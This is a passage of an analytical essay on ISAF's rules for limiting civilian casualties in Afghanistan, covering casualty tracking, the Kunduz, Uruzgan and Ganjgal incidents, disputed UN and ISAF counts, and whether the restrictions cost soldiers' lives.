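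McChrystal took command on 15 June, a week after that approval, and signed his directive at the start of July, so he had little time to learn from the job. The core of the directive was already in a report by an investigating general and a small team with experience of operations, air support and law. *New Directive on Air Strikes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) quotes McChrystal's spokesman, Rear Admiral Smith, defending the coming change by saying that people wanted "to see changes in behavior", which sounds like a response to complaints.

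The inquiry had also drawn on critics' work. The investigators took statements from villagers and NGOs, and praised the Afghan commission's report as balanced and thorough, which was very different from how Callan had treated the villagers at Azizabad. They wanted humanitarian organisations to be able to reach senior commanders at very short notice.

Military officials were more cautious about the weapon itself. A Pentagon spokesman said that the B-1B had lost sight of its target on the long approach to its bombing run, and the inquiry called for a review of the aircraft used for close air support. During that review, Petraeus said he thought the bomber should "remain in the mix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Afghan procedure faulted*. Suhrke concluded that attention to the kind of ordnance, along with greater accountability, remains central to protecting civilians.

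McChrystal's contribution was mainly to make people take the order seriously. He told Sewall and Lewis that directives would have little or no effect without emphasis from the top, and the neglect of McNeill's rules supports this. He also told them that early in his command he had defended his forces' accounts against Afghan allegations, later found out that the first American assessments were wrong, and had to apologise. In this case, he learned from being corrected by Afghans.

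Outsiders also gained access to the people drafting policy. In Kabul, Kolenda met Rachel Reid of Human Rights Watch, Erica Gaston of the advocacy group CIVIC and several UN officials. He then worked on reform recommendations with McChrystal's chief legal adviser and other staff. These meetings probably influenced later measures more than the first order, the July directive, because it appeared so quickly.

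### Kunduz, September 2009

On 4 September 2009, two months after the new directive, two fuel tankers hijacked by insurgents stalled near a river in Kunduz province. Villagers came with cans to collect free fuel. German officers responsible for the area ordered an air strike, and American F-15E jets hit each tanker with a 500-pound bomb. The German troops believed the insurgents were preparing the fuel for a suicide attack on their nearby base, AINonline reports.

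The UN mission counted 74 civilians killed in the strike, many of them children. Sewall and Lewis put the number at about 30. German officials at first denied any civilian deaths, and the army's chief of staff and the defence minister eventually resigned. McChrystal waded through the river to inspect the tankers and visited the wounded in hospital. ISAF nonetheless refused the UN's requests for the unclassified version of its own report.

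Rules made after a disaster address that kind of attack and leave civilians exposed to others. The directive's hard limit on bombing applied to residential compounds, because Azizabad and Granai had been attacks on houses. It did not cover a crowd around a truck, such as the one bombed at Kunduz. After Kunduz, ISAF redefined "troops in contact", the term for soldiers in a firefight, so that officers could not claim self-defence for attacks that did not qualify. Sewall and Lewis found that only the directive of August 2010, eleven months after Kunduz, dealt with air strikes on targets other than buildings.

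### Do the explanations compete?

Disasters explain the timing of the revisions better than anything else, but they don't explain why earlier disasters changed so little. In December 2001 American aircraft struck a convoy that, according to the Afghan government, included tribal leaders, and in July 2002 a gunship fired on a wedding party at Deh Rawud. Lewis calls these probably the two highest-profile incidents of the early war, yet ISAF didn't issue its first tactical directive until five years later.

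Doctrine is part of the explanation. An officer who believes that the war depends on the population's support will see a strike on a wedding as a military failure, while one who is hunting al-Qaeda may see only a tragic accident. Small Wars Journal's *Army History Finds Early Missteps in Afghanistan* notes that Barno had adopted counterinsurgency in autumn 2003. His halt to planned strikes therefore supports Suhrke's argument as well as the view that commanders learned in the field.

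But doctrine was available long before most of the force acted on it. In early 2009, Fick and Nagl were still urging the military to apply to Afghanistan a manual that had changed American strategy in Iraq two years earlier (*Counterinsurgency Field Manual*, 2009). McNeill's counterinsurgency reasoning in 2007 had not been enough either. Commanders began enforcing the idea in 2009, when the Granai airstrike gave them the occasion to do so.

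Suhrke's verdict on the critics is fair if read strictly. The revision after Azizabad looks like an immediate effect of outside pressure, but Sewall and Lewis described its content as similar to that of the 2007 directive, so Suhrke could reasonably decline to count it as a serious effort. Iraq makes her finding harder to generalize. Lewis recounts that shootings at checkpoints and near convoys there caused an outcry from the press and aid groups, especially after American troops fired on a car carrying the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena. In mid-2005, more than a year before the new manual, the command made efforts to prevent such casualties that were widely seen as successful. American forces in Iraq were already turning to counterinsurgency by then, so outside pressure may not have been the only cause, but it appears to have worked fairly quickly.

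The two explanations are compatible because Karzai's anger mattered to commanders for military reasons. USIP's *Failed Relations between Hamid Karzai and the United States* describes his conviction that civilian casualties would eventually destroy Afghan support for his government and the coalition. Petraeus came to a similar view, saying that the casualties "were threatening the entire relationship between Karzai and the coalition". Under counterinsurgency doctrine, the coalition needed Karzai's government to succeed, so his complaints became a military problem. In a campaign that did not depend on a local government, the same complaints would matter much less.

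The Open Society Foundations report by Kolenda, Reid and Chris Rogers also credits both the command and its critics. They interviewed more than 60 people, including Karzai, Petraeus and Allen. Many called Azizabad pivotal, and several said senior leadership mattered most in making the reforms work. Both answers deserve some caution. The interviewees were mostly senior officials and specialists, who could be expected to notice leadership. The authors had also taken part in these events, Kolenda as an adviser to ISAF's commanders and Reid and Rogers as researchers for human rights groups. Their decision to split the credit may be accurate, but it also suits everyone involved.

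Learning by commanders in the field is the weakest explanation for the changes of 2008 and early 2009. Barno's case shows that a commander could reach the right conclusion without a scandal, but also that the conclusion might not outlast his command. The explanation is stronger for changes after mid-2009, because by then ISAF was collecting better records of the harm it caused and had commanders who wanted to use them.

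### Which practitioners?

People who say that restraint came from "practitioners" may mean generals, staff analysts, pilots or infantry soldiers, who had very different degrees of influence on the rules.

Only generals changed the orders for the whole force. Most did so after someone else brought them the problem, and Barno is the clearest exception.

Analysts and advisers supplied much of the reasoning. Lewis examined hundreds of incidents and found that in half of them troops had mistaken civilians for combatants. Allen told Kolenda and colleagues that when his command investigated such cases, it found that civilians had often been "doing normal things" that observers took for hostile acts. That finding led to the presumption of civilian status in his 2011 directive. Of all the revisions, this one can be traced most clearly to evidence from the field.

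Analysts seem to have mattered mainly when a general wanted their answers. In a 2011 study based on more than 200 interviews, Lewis and Lieutenant Colonel Michael Messer found that the military's lessons-learned offices in Afghanistan made no significant contribution to adaptation. The offices lacked staff and training, and often failed to share what they knew.

Pilots could practise restraint without writing any rules. One of the Royal Air Force commanders who said that Britain already followed McChrystal's standard told reporters that his crews asked "Should I drop?" rather than "Could I drop?". He described a Harrier pilot who had released two laser-guided bombs at a vehicle carrying a suspected bomb-maker. The vehicle stopped unexpectedly near a compound with about half a dozen people outside. The ground commander couldn't link them to the suspect, so the pilot steered the falling bombs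 into open ground. The story shows skill and good judgement, but the air force chose to tell it. Even if the British had the rule first, ISAF may not have copied it from them.

Infantry soldiers had the most direct experience of the fighting, and some accepted the need for restraint. A platoon sergeant told Sewall and Lewis that a soldier had to work out whether firing or holding fire served "the greater good". Others complained that the rules were too restrictive. Joseph Felter, a retired colonel who advised both McChrystal and Petraeus, was disappointed by those complaints but sympathised with young soldiers who saw their friends die and had only a narrow view of the battlefield. Ordinary troops most clearly influenced the directives in 2010, when their complaints helped bring about Petraeus's revision.

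## How were civilian casualties counted, and did they fall?

In the first years of the war, nobody kept a reliable count of the civilians killed. According to Science (2014), the number who died between 2001 and 2006 will never be known. The UN mission began publishing annual totals only in 2007. ISAF's headquarters knew little more than outsiders did. When villagers said an air strike had killed a family, officials sometimes could not tell whether any of their forces had been in the area. They either denied the report and later had to correct themselves, as they did after Azizabad, or announced an investigation that took weeks.

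### The tracking cell and the mitigation team

McKiernan set up a cell to track civilian casualties in 2008. It started as two people, neither of them soldiers, with one spreadsheet in the joint operations centre in Kabul. They recorded when and where each operation happened, which units took part, and whether any fighters or civilians had died. When an allegation arrived, they looked for a unit that had been nearby and had fired its weapons. If they found none, ISAF could reject the claim. If they found one that had reported no civilian casualties, they could ask it for more information. Lewis has described the cell's original purpose as public relations, because ISAF needed to know what its own troops had done in order to contest allegations.

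The spreadsheet's accuracy depended on reports from the units that had done the shooting. An order issued a month before Azizabad required troops to report any allegation within two hours, whoever made it, and to send a fuller account eight hours later. They then had another 72 hours to recommend whether to investigate. Units still sent in wrong or incomplete information. Some commanders investigated every incident, while others did so only if they suspected neglect or a crime.

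McChrystal tightened the procedure in 2009. A unit that knew or suspected it had hurt civilians had to report as soon as the fight ended and follow up within four hours with a detailed account. It had to send a second report within four hours of returning to base, or within 24 hours if it stayed out. It then had a day to recommend whether ISAF's commander should order a formal investigation. Even if it recommended none, it had to submit a review of the incident, including any lessons, within nine days.

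ISAF could send a joint incident assessment team within 24 hours to check the unit's account. The team usually included officers with operational experience, military lawyers and medical staff, and ISAF tried to include a woman who could talk to Afghan women and children. The team questioned the troops, watched the footage, collected evidence at the site and reported within 72 hours. It could work that fast because it only had to establish what had happened and left misconduct to a formal investigation. ISAF encouraged the teams to interview villagers, but the teams did not always do so, and victims often complained that nobody had interviewed them.

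One team landed during the firefight. ISAF troops were rumoured to have killed an important village elder, but the team found him alive and filmed him. Petraeus walked to the presidential palace to show Karzai the footage on an iPad.

Once the cell had enough records, it could use them to analyze trends as well as for rebuttals. A study excerpted by the ICRC dates the first such analysis to late 2009. According to another document in the same collection, the cell's data led to the order on safe driving that McChrystal signed on 30 August of that year. If both are right, the order rested on a few months of records. The problem was real, though, as ISAF's figures show that its convoys killed or injured 199 civilians in traffic between 2008 and 2010.

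In 2011 ISAF expanded the cell into the Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team, led by a colonel with military and civilian staff. The team still kept the count, but it also studied particular weapons and kinds of operation to find out why civilians were getting hurt. A working group reviewed incidents and sent recommendations to a board under ISAF's deputy commander. The recommendations could lead to new guidelines or a fragmentary order, and the team then checked whether units complied. Analysts worked out the safest angle for a warning shot fired into the air, and officials measured the thickness of house walls in different areas to see whether they would stop a bullet. Allen followed the figures himself and sometimes sent whole units for retraining because of them.

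### From a convoy in Uruzgan to new guidance

On 21 February 2010 a US Special Forces team was operating with Afghan troops in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. Three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians were on the road about seven miles away. The American ground commander could not see them, so he relied on the crew of a Predator drone, who followed the vehicles on video from an air base in Nevada for three and a half hours. Intercepted messages described insurgents gathering to attack his force, and he came to believe the vehicles were bringing reinforcements.

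A Kiowa helicopter attacked the convoy with missiles and rockets, and its crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes, a sign that women and children were present. The attack killed up to 23 people and wounded 12. Two children had been spotted near the vehicles before the attack, but the drone crew had led the ground commander to believe that only armed insurgents were inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

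McChrystal had Major General Timothy McHale investigate. McHale found that the drone crew had ignored or played down anything that suggested the convoy was harmless. The command posts that should have checked the crew's reports did not. But the ground commander had shown "tactical patience", as ISAF's commanders had been asking of their officers, by letting the situation develop for hours. Waiting did not save anyone, because the information he eventually received was wrong.

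The counting system also failed. Staff at two command posts had reason to think civilians were dead but waited 12 hours before reporting it.

McChrystal released the findings on 29 May, a little over three months after the attack. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) lists the actions he took. He reprimanded four officers, some of them senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. He ordered a mobile team to visit command posts to test and train their staff, including on how to identify a combatant before attacking. Units named in the report had to retrain on reporting casualties. Troops preparing to deploy would practise harder scenarios based on real cases and learn standard terms, so that they would use words consistently under stress.

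McChrystal had less power over the drone crew because they belonged to the Air Force. He could only ask Air Force headquarters to investigate them and to write guidance on the use of remotely piloted aircraft. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, acknowledged mistakes and said the findings needed action, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Two months after the findings came out, Petraeus's directive extended the strict limits on strikes from residential compounds to other targets, including cars on a road. The Uruzgan attack may well have influenced that change, although it was not among the announced recommendations. The new rule alone probably would not have stopped the attack, because an officer who trusted the drone crew could have concluded in good faith that every passenger was a fighter.

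### What the analysts found

An investigation like McHale's explains one attack, so the Joint Civilian Casualty Study compared many to find out which mistakes kept recurring. Sewall and Lewis completed it in August 2010, following two 2009 studies by Lewis's division of the Joint Staff, the first of which was a quick review of the Granai strike. They also interviewed people from McChrystal down to a platoon sergeant, so they could compare what a directive was meant to do with how soldiers understood it.

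Their most important finding was that misidentification, in which troops mistake civilians for the enemy, was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In his 2013 paper for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, Lewis distinguished this from collateral damage, in which troops attack a real enemy and also hurt people nearby. Typical victims of misidentification were a driver who did not respond to warnings at a checkpoint, or men digging beside a road that military convoys used.

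The difference between collateral damage and misidentification matters because the usual safeguards, such as smaller bombs and better forecasts, address only the first. If everyone in the chain of command mistakes a carload of civilians for fighters, the collateral damage estimate for the strike may be zero. Lewis noted that the United States had put considerable effort into reducing collateral damage and much less into reducing misidentification. He suggested more time watching how people normally behave in a place, more patience where possible, and long-range optics that help soldiers tell a long-handled tool from a weapon.

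According to Lewis, reliable civilian casualty figures were available only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, and getting them took reporting rules, policies and a dedicated staff. He thought a headquarters should track civilian casualties as routinely as it tracks its own losses and the enemies it has killed or captured. He wanted the methods kept "on the shelf" so that the next force could count from the start, because he saw little sign that lessons from one war were being applied in another.

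Lewis also found that tactical directives were more effective when they addressed the factors that led to civilian deaths, and that some guidance had inadvertently taken away nonlethal options. He did not name the orders responsible, but taking away those options could backfire. For example, a sentry who has no way to warn a driver from a distance has to choose between shooting and letting the car come on.

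An ISAF directive of April 2010 instead gave soldiers more ways to warn drivers. They could use laser dazzlers, paintball guns and chalk bullets, which make a loud noise when they hit a vehicle. Over the next eight months, deaths from escalation of force were half those in the same months of 2009, according to Vice's *Secrets or Solutions*.

#### Drones and manned aircraft

Harm data can also show that a widely held belief is wrong. Common Dreams (2013) reported that in May 2013 President Barack Obama called conventional aircraft and missiles "far less precise than drones" and likely to cause more civilian casualties. Human rights groups had also said that the Air Force's drones in Afghanistan rarely fired on civilians, though they often supplied the information for attacks that killed civilians.

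Lewis compared strikes by drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. His study is classified, but Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) quotes from the public summary. Drone strikes caused about the same number of civilian casualties "per incident" as manned aircraft, but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause them "per engagement". The excerpt does not define either term, but an engagement is most naturally read as any attack by an aircraft, and an incident as one that hurts civilians. On that reading, a drone strike was about ten times as likely as a manned strike to harm civilians, but the strikes that did so caused about the same number of casualties with either kind of aircraft.

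Drones accounted for 5 or 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in that period. If the tenfold difference applied to each weapon released, which is a rough assumption, drones would have carried out more than a third of the air attacks that harmed civilians.

In a 2013 article, Lewis and Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict gave one reason for the difference, which was that drone operators and analysts had received limited training in how to avoid harming civilians. This explanation is more hopeful than a flaw in the aircraft, because training can be fixed. Geographical Imaginations suggests a problem that is harder to fix: a sharp picture does not help much if the viewer misunderstands what people are doing, and hours of video may draw a distant crew so far into a fight that they see threats everywhere.

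The comparison is limited because drones and manned aircraft may have flown different kinds of mission. Many manned strikes also depended on drone video, including the one in Uruzgan, which a simple comparison would count against the helicopter. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that greater precision alone made drones safer for civilians. A precise missile can still hit civilians if the target has been misidentified.

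### Two counts that disagree

The UN and ISAF both published figures showing that pro-government or coalition forces killed fewer civilians over time. The UN and ISAF did not count the same deaths, so the table gives each comparison separately. The UN totals are from the ICRC. The ISAF figures are from *Science*, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau Recommends* (2011), and from a statement on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

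| Years | Civilians counted | Source of count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2009 | Killed by international and Afghan government forces | UN | 828 to 596 (down 28%) |
| 2009 to 2012 | Killed by international and Afghan government forces | UN | 596 to 316 (down 47%) |
| 2009 to 2010 | Killed by ISAF | ISAF | Down 26% |
| 2010 to 2013 | Killed by ISAF aircraft | ISAF | 89 to 16 (down 82%) |
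| 2012 to 2013 | Killed or wounded by ISAF | ISAF | Down 60% |
| 2012 to 2013 | Killed or wounded in air strikes | ISAF | Down 80% |
| 2011 to 2013 | Killed by all sides | ISAF | 1,320 to 1,685 (up 28%) |

The UN generally counted far more deaths than ISAF. For 2009 alone it attributed 2,226 deaths to the two sides, 1,630 to insurgents and 596 to pro-government forces. ISAF recorded 2,537 civilian deaths from all causes for 2009 and 2010 together, according to Time's *Civilian Casualties on the Rise in Afghanistan*. The UN attributed about 360 deaths to air strikes in 2009, 61 percent of those it blamed on pro-government forces, while ISAF recorded 89 deaths from its aircraft in 2010. Such a steep fall in one year is unlikely, so part of the gap probably comes from the way each organisation counted.

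ISAF recorded only what its own troops saw, and it had no presence in some provinces. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Counting the Dead in Afghanistan* reports that ISAF did not dispute the accuracy of the UN's figures. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan* notes that ISAF found it especially hard to account for deaths caused by special operations forces or secret agencies. The UN mission could draw on informants in the communities where people had died. The UN's totals for pro-government forces also included deaths caused by Afghan soldiers and police, so they are a poor measure of ISAF's conduct alone.

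The two organisations also disagreed about who was a civilian. The UN mission, UNAMA, applied the standards of international humanitarian law. It did not presume that men of fighting age were civilians, and it left a death out of its total if the victim's status remained uncertain, so its figures are probably too low as well. ISAF used a different definition. In one 2010 briefing, its staff counted only women and children as civilian casualties, so the chart left out civilian men.

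Night raids show how much this could matter. Drawing partly on research for the Open Society Foundations, Common Dreams (2011) calculated that troops had killed about 2,000 people over six months, in just over 400 raids in which shots were fired. Since most raids had a single target, the article argued that most of the dead were not the people the troops had come for. Some of these others may have been armed companions of the target rather than civilians, but the raiding force was often the first to decide how to classify them.

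ISAF's own numbers also changed as investigations progressed. The first data it released showed that civilian deaths caused by ISAF fell by 26 percent from 2009 to 2010. Later data raised the count of civilian casualties it caused in 2010 by 15 percent. If the count of deaths was raised by the same proportion and the 2009 figure did not change, deaths fell by about 15 percent.

These problems make the exact size of the decline uncertain, but the decline was probably real. The UN and ISAF figures moved in the same direction, and reporting improved after 2009, which should have raised the later counts.

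### Did the orders cause the fall?

Two other changes in the same years could each have altered the number of deaths without anyone becoming more careful. An extra 30,000 American troops began arriving early in 2010 and moved into heavily contested areas in the south, and in 2011 ISAF began handing the fighting over to Afghan forces.

The UN's figure fell by 28 percent from 2008 to 2009, before those 30,000 troops arrived and well before the handover. The timing is consistent with the orders having reduced deaths, but McChrystal's directive was in force for only half of 2009, and annual totals depend heavily on a few disasters. By the UN's count, the Azizabad airstrike alone caused about 90 of the 828 deaths in 2008.

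The effect of the surge is harder to judge because it could have either raised or lowered civilian deaths. More troops in dangerous places meant more fighting, and the Los Angeles Times reported that civilian casualties were rising in the spring of 2010 for this reason. If deaths fell despite the extra fighting, that is evidence that the orders helped. But reinforcements also eased the shortage of soldiers that had made ISAF rely on aircraft, so the surge may explain some of the decline in deaths from air strikes.

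The halving of escalation-of-force deaths after April 2010 is better evidence. The comparison uses the same months of the year, so seasonal changes in the fighting cannot explain the drop. More troops should also have meant more convoys and checkpoints, and so more chances for such deaths. Other improvements in training may have contributed, but the drop is what one would expect if soldiers had new ways to warn drivers and used them.

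Shortland, Sari and Nader (2019), in *Recounting the Dead*, made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes. They used ISAF's records for 2010 to 2013, which Britain's Ministry of Defence had released to Shortland. To measure what they called ISAF's "lethality" towards civilians, they counted the operations that killed or injured any civilian and the casualties those operations caused. They found that casualties caused by ISAF fell overall, but that the change differed between air and ground operations. If every soldier had simply become more careful, the decline would probably have been more even. The difference could reflect the repeated tightening of air strike rules, but it could also reflect a change in how ISAF fought.

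By ISAF's count, civilian deaths from its aircraft fell by 82 percent between 2010 and 2013, and Science reports that the number of deaths per air strike halved. Together, these figures imply that the number of strikes fell by nearly two thirds, though "strikes" here probably means those that hurt civilians, since the data cover civilian casualties. Flying fewer missions could explain the drop in harmful strikes, but not why the remaining ones killed half as many people on average. That suggests crews and controllers had also changed what they attacked or how.

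The handover is the most serious problem with crediting the orders for the last part of the decline. By September 2012 the Afghan government was leading more than 80 percent of security operations. ISAF attributed the sharp fall in 2013 to its own strict discipline, but its troops were doing much less of the fighting. NATO had limited the bombing of homes only in June 2012, so the effects of that limit and of the handover are almost impossible to separate. The UN series is more useful for the earlier years because it includes deaths caused by Afghan forces, so its fall to 316 in 2012 cannot be explained by deaths moving from ISAF's count to the Afghans'.

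The orders very probably saved lives, most clearly on the roads and in the strikes that ISAF still carried out. The number of lives saved is unknown, and the 60 and 80 percent reductions of 2013 overstate what restraint achieved.

### When the rules were loosened

From 2017 the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, so its aircraft no longer had to wait for Taliban fighters to come near friendly troops before striking. In 2018 the coalition dropped more than 7,362 bombs. The UN counted at least 536 civilians killed from the air that year. In 2012 it had attributed 316 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces by every means, including shootings on the ground.

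This suggests that the handover alone does not explain the earlier decline. By 2018, Afghan forces had been leading the fighting for years, and far fewer foreign troops remained. If a smaller foreign role were enough to keep deaths low, they should have stayed low.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the UN's figure for 2018 includes deaths caused by Afghan aircraft and the war itself had changed. Much of the increase may also have come from dropping more bombs, without each strike becoming more careless. But the rules also affect how many bombs are dropped. An order that limits when aircraft may attack prevents some strikes, and those strikes can go ahead once commanders remove it.

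The coalition also became less able to study the damage. It shrank the mitigation team, which fell behind on its reports, and stopped releasing data on civilian harm.

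## Did the restrictions cost soldiers' lives?

Many troops who fought under McChrystal's directive believed that its protections for Afghan civilians were getting soldiers killed. Complaints began within days of the order, and by mid-2010 there were enough to help change it.

### What the soldiers said

Three days after NATO released the directive, Captain Michael Waldrop, who had commanded ground troops in Afghanistan, wrote in the Orlando Sentinel that without air support his men "would have sustained many more casualties and deaths". The Washington Times (2009) quoted him in an opinion piece, which added that Helmand, a province nearly as large as West Virginia, had only 650 Afghan soldiers to join in house searches. The piece argued that the best way to save civilians was to beat the insurgents quickly, and cited Iraq, where civilian deaths fell from about 25,800 in 2006 to 8,300 in 2008,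 during the American troop surge. But the surge doesn't clearly support this argument, because Petraeus ran it as a counterinsurgency campaign to protect the population.

In February 2010, an Associated Press reporter in Marjah watched a Marine lieutenant plead by radio for an air strike on a compound from which he believed a sniper was firing. His superiors refused because civilians might be inside and the Marines had seen no muzzle flash to prove the gunman was there, according to CBS News' *Soldiers Decry Military's Use of Force Rules*, which carried the report.

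Another Marine lieutenant in Marjah had almost stopped asking for air support. He spent too long on the radio justifying each request, and the aircraft came late or not at all, or the pilots were reluctant to drop bombs. "I'm better off just trying to fight my fight," he told the New York Times, whose report appeared in NBC News' *General faces unease from 'handcuffed' troops*. A count of refused strikes would therefore understate the problem, because it would omit the requests that officers had stopped making.

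Soldiers also said the Taliban had learned the rules. An army major recalled that firefights used to last about half an hour because the insurgents slipped away before the aircraft arrived, but that they now stayed, sometimes for hours. Troops told the AP that a man could shoot at them from a building, put down his rifle and walk out, and they could not fire unless he was armed or they had seen him drop the weapon. Nobody knew how often this happened. Small Wars Journal's *Rules of Engagement* (2010) quoted C. J. Chivers of the New York Times, who wrote that both sides knew the rules, and that what one side saw as constraints could look like an opportunity to the other. Some patrol leaders sent men briefly into the open to draw fire, hoping that a pilot who saw the insurgents shooting would be allowed to attack.

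Some of the anger was about the theory behind the orders. A sergeant wished for generals who "remembered what it was like when they were down in a platoon". In *The Runaway General* (Hastings, 2010), the magazine profile that ended McChrystal's command, a soldier complained that the general's rules put troops in even greater danger. McChrystal told another that winning hearts and minds was "a coldblooded thing", and that the Russians had killed a million Afghans without success. RAND's *Why U.S. Soldiers in Afghanistan Are So Frustrated* (2010) argued that the restrictive rules reflected a deeper problem, that it was not entirely clear why American soldiers were trying to win over the population.

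Most of these witnesses spoke anonymously, soldiers often complain, and each witness knew only part of the story. The lieutenant in the poppy field knew that someone was shooting at his men, but neither he nor the officer who refused him knew who else was in the compound. Still, the accounts agree on many details, and some came from experienced officers. An army colonel said that the troops hated the rules and that the force was "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory".

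Some of the restrictions came from officers below McChrystal. The AP reported that officers feared for their careers if they called in a strike that killed civilians, and McChrystal had just reprimanded four officers over the Uruzgan attack. A worried officer has reason to ask for a little more certainty than the directive requires, and so does the superior who must approve the request. After an order passes through several headquarters, the patrol may face a much stricter rule than the one McChrystal signed.

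### The battle of Ganjgal

On 8 September 2009, two months after the directive, about 100 Afghan troops and border police and their American advisers walked up a valley toward the village of Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border in Kunar province. The village elders had publicly disavowed the Taliban, and the Afghans were to search the village and then meet the elders. The column set out at about 5:30 a.m., according to *Battlescape*, the U.S. Army's account of the battle. When the leading Marine was within 100 metres of the village, insurgents opened fire from the houses and the surrounding hills.

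Three US Marines and a Navy medic at the front became trapped in a courtyard. Further back, Captain William Swenson, an army adviser to the border police, called for artillery on targets chosen before the operation and for smoke shells to hide the men as they withdrew. The request went to a battalion operations centre at a nearby base. Artillery crews fired four salvoes in the first hour, three of them ineffective. The operations centre authorised no more salvoes from 6:39 am until 4:15 pm.

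Jonathan Landay, a reporter for McClatchy Newspapers, was pinned down with the advisers in the ambush. In *'We're pinned down'*, he wrote that commanders refused the artillery "citing new rules to avoid civilian casualties", although the men in the valley had told them repeatedly that the targets were not near the village. He also saw women and children there carrying ammunition to the insurgents.

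The men waited more than an hour for helicopters that were supposed to be five minutes away. Radio contact with the four in front ended at about 6:30, and the first helicopters came at 7:15. Swenson and others later drove back into the valley several times to collect the wounded, and eventually found the four men dead in a trench. They were First Lieutenant Michael Johnson, Gunnery Sergeant Edwin Johnson, Staff Sergeant Aaron Kenefick and the medic, Petty Officer James Layton. Sergeant First Class Kenneth Westbrook, Swenson's fellow adviser, died of his wounds in October. Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010) also lists eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter killed, while the text recommending Swenson for a medal puts the total at 15 dead.

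Swenson partly blamed the directive. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review* (2013), he told investigators within eight days of the battle that it had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult requests for artillery, and that the operations centre had turned him down because civilians and their houses were too close. He said the authority to approve fire lay "at an echelon above reality". A fellow officer had to ask for smoke seven times, and most of the casualties came as the men withdrew without it.

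#### Who the investigators blamed

The Army and Marine colonels who investigated disagreed with him about the directive. Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*, a McClatchy report on the leaked summary, says they found that the directive had not caused the lack of artillery support, although officers in the battle had believed it did. They blamed the officers at the base. The commander was on leave and his deputy was elsewhere. Two majors kept leaving the operations centre, and a captain who had already worked the night shift ran it for more than four hours. Nobody sent a relief force. Three officers received reprimands.

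One of the majors said he refused artillery because he did not know where the friendly troops were, the targets were close to the village, and the radio calls were garbled or incomplete. The investigators accepted that crowded radio channels had caused some confusion, but not that this explained nearly ten hours without artillery. *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010), an article on Military.com, suggested that the staff were more afraid of hitting their own side than of hitting civilians. It described a team in Iraq that checked the coordinates of a mosque about a dozen times before a planned strike, then found that the soldiers on the ground had meant a different mosque.

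The investigators' conclusion about the helicopters is convincing. An officer refused to divert one that was minutes away because the request had not gone through brigade headquarters and the aircraft had another task, reasons that had nothing to do with the directive. The investigators called the refusal "technically correct on procedural grounds" but "devastating in its consequences", and thought it highly probable that the four men at the front died during the delay.

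On the artillery, the verdict is less secure. The directive's public text restricted fire on residential compounds, which hardly covers shells aimed at a hillside or smoke to hide a retreat, and it kept the right of self-defence for troops with no other options. On paper, then, Swenson should have got his support. But the village was among the major's reasons, and the directive had told officers at every level to limit such fire wherever civilians were likely to be hurt. A tired or inexperienced officer could easily have taken that as a reason to say no. The colonels were also working for a general who served under McChrystal. (The general's public summary put the delay down to poor planning of fire and air support before the mission. Swenson said that the plan had been sound and had failed in execution.)

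A sergeant responsible for fire support and an Air Force controller at the base both tried to help early on, but "higher echelons" overruled them, according to the passage quoted in *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010). Swenson said that after the battle the battalion began using artillery more liberally, and that fewer rockets hit its base as a result. McChrystal's directive was still in force, so the battalion could have fired more freely before the battle.

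Swenson later suspected that his criticism had been held against him. Staff in Kabul failed to forward his commander's recommendation for the Medal of Honor, and Petraeus had recommended a lesser award. The Department of Defense Inspector General blamed an unreliable awards office and found no misconduct by any senior official. The president eventually approved the Medal of Honor.

### The finding of no apparent cost

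In his 2013 paper for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, Lewis wrote that the efforts to reduce civilian casualties in Afghanistan had come at "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness". He added that they had not increased the number of the force's own troops killed or wounded. If he is right, the soldiers were mistaken about the overall effect of the orders, though they may have been right about particular fights.

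Lewis attributed the finding to "analysis of available data" but gave no figures and did not say which periods or units he had compared or how he had measured effectiveness. The paper condenses about four years of work and lists the earlier studies, including a 2012 update on civilian casualties, so the numbers may be in one of those. He was also arguing that the military should adopt the same measures in other wars, which is an easier case to make if they have no drawbacks.

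Though the raw death tolls seem to contradict him, they can't show whether the orders killed soldiers. The Pulitzer Center reported that 102 foreign troops died in June 2010, the most in any month of the war until then. July was the deadliest month yet for Americans. But Petraeus told the Senate that by the end of August there would be more than three times as many American troops in Afghanistan as in early 2009. If each soldier's risk had stayed the same, American deaths would have roughly tripled. Many of the new troops also went to the most contested districts, and the record months fell in the summer fighting season.

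Roadside bombs further complicate the comparison. An analyst might leave out these deaths because an air strike cannot save a man who has already stepped on a buried bomb, but the orders may have contributed to some of them. Soldiers told the New York Times that the limits on entering houses made it easier for insurgents to store weapons and assemble bombs. The orders may also have prevented some attacks on soldiers. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* describes a study that found insurgent violence rose after ISAF harmed civilians.

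A better test would compare the number of soldiers killed or wounded per firefight before and after July 2009, in the same districts and months of the year. It could also compare battalions that added their own limits with those that did not. Lewis did not say whether anyone had made either comparison.

Even a careful comparison could miss a small rise in deaths caused by the restrictions. Five Americans died as a result of the battle of Ganjgal, but in a summer when about a hundred foreign troops could die in a month, five more or fewer would look like chance. Lewis had access to classified records and had studied hundreds of incidents, so he would probably have noticed if a lack of fire support had caused many more deaths. His finding is reasonable evidence against a large rise, but it doesn't rule out the smaller one that Swenson and others described.

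### How much risk should a soldier accept?

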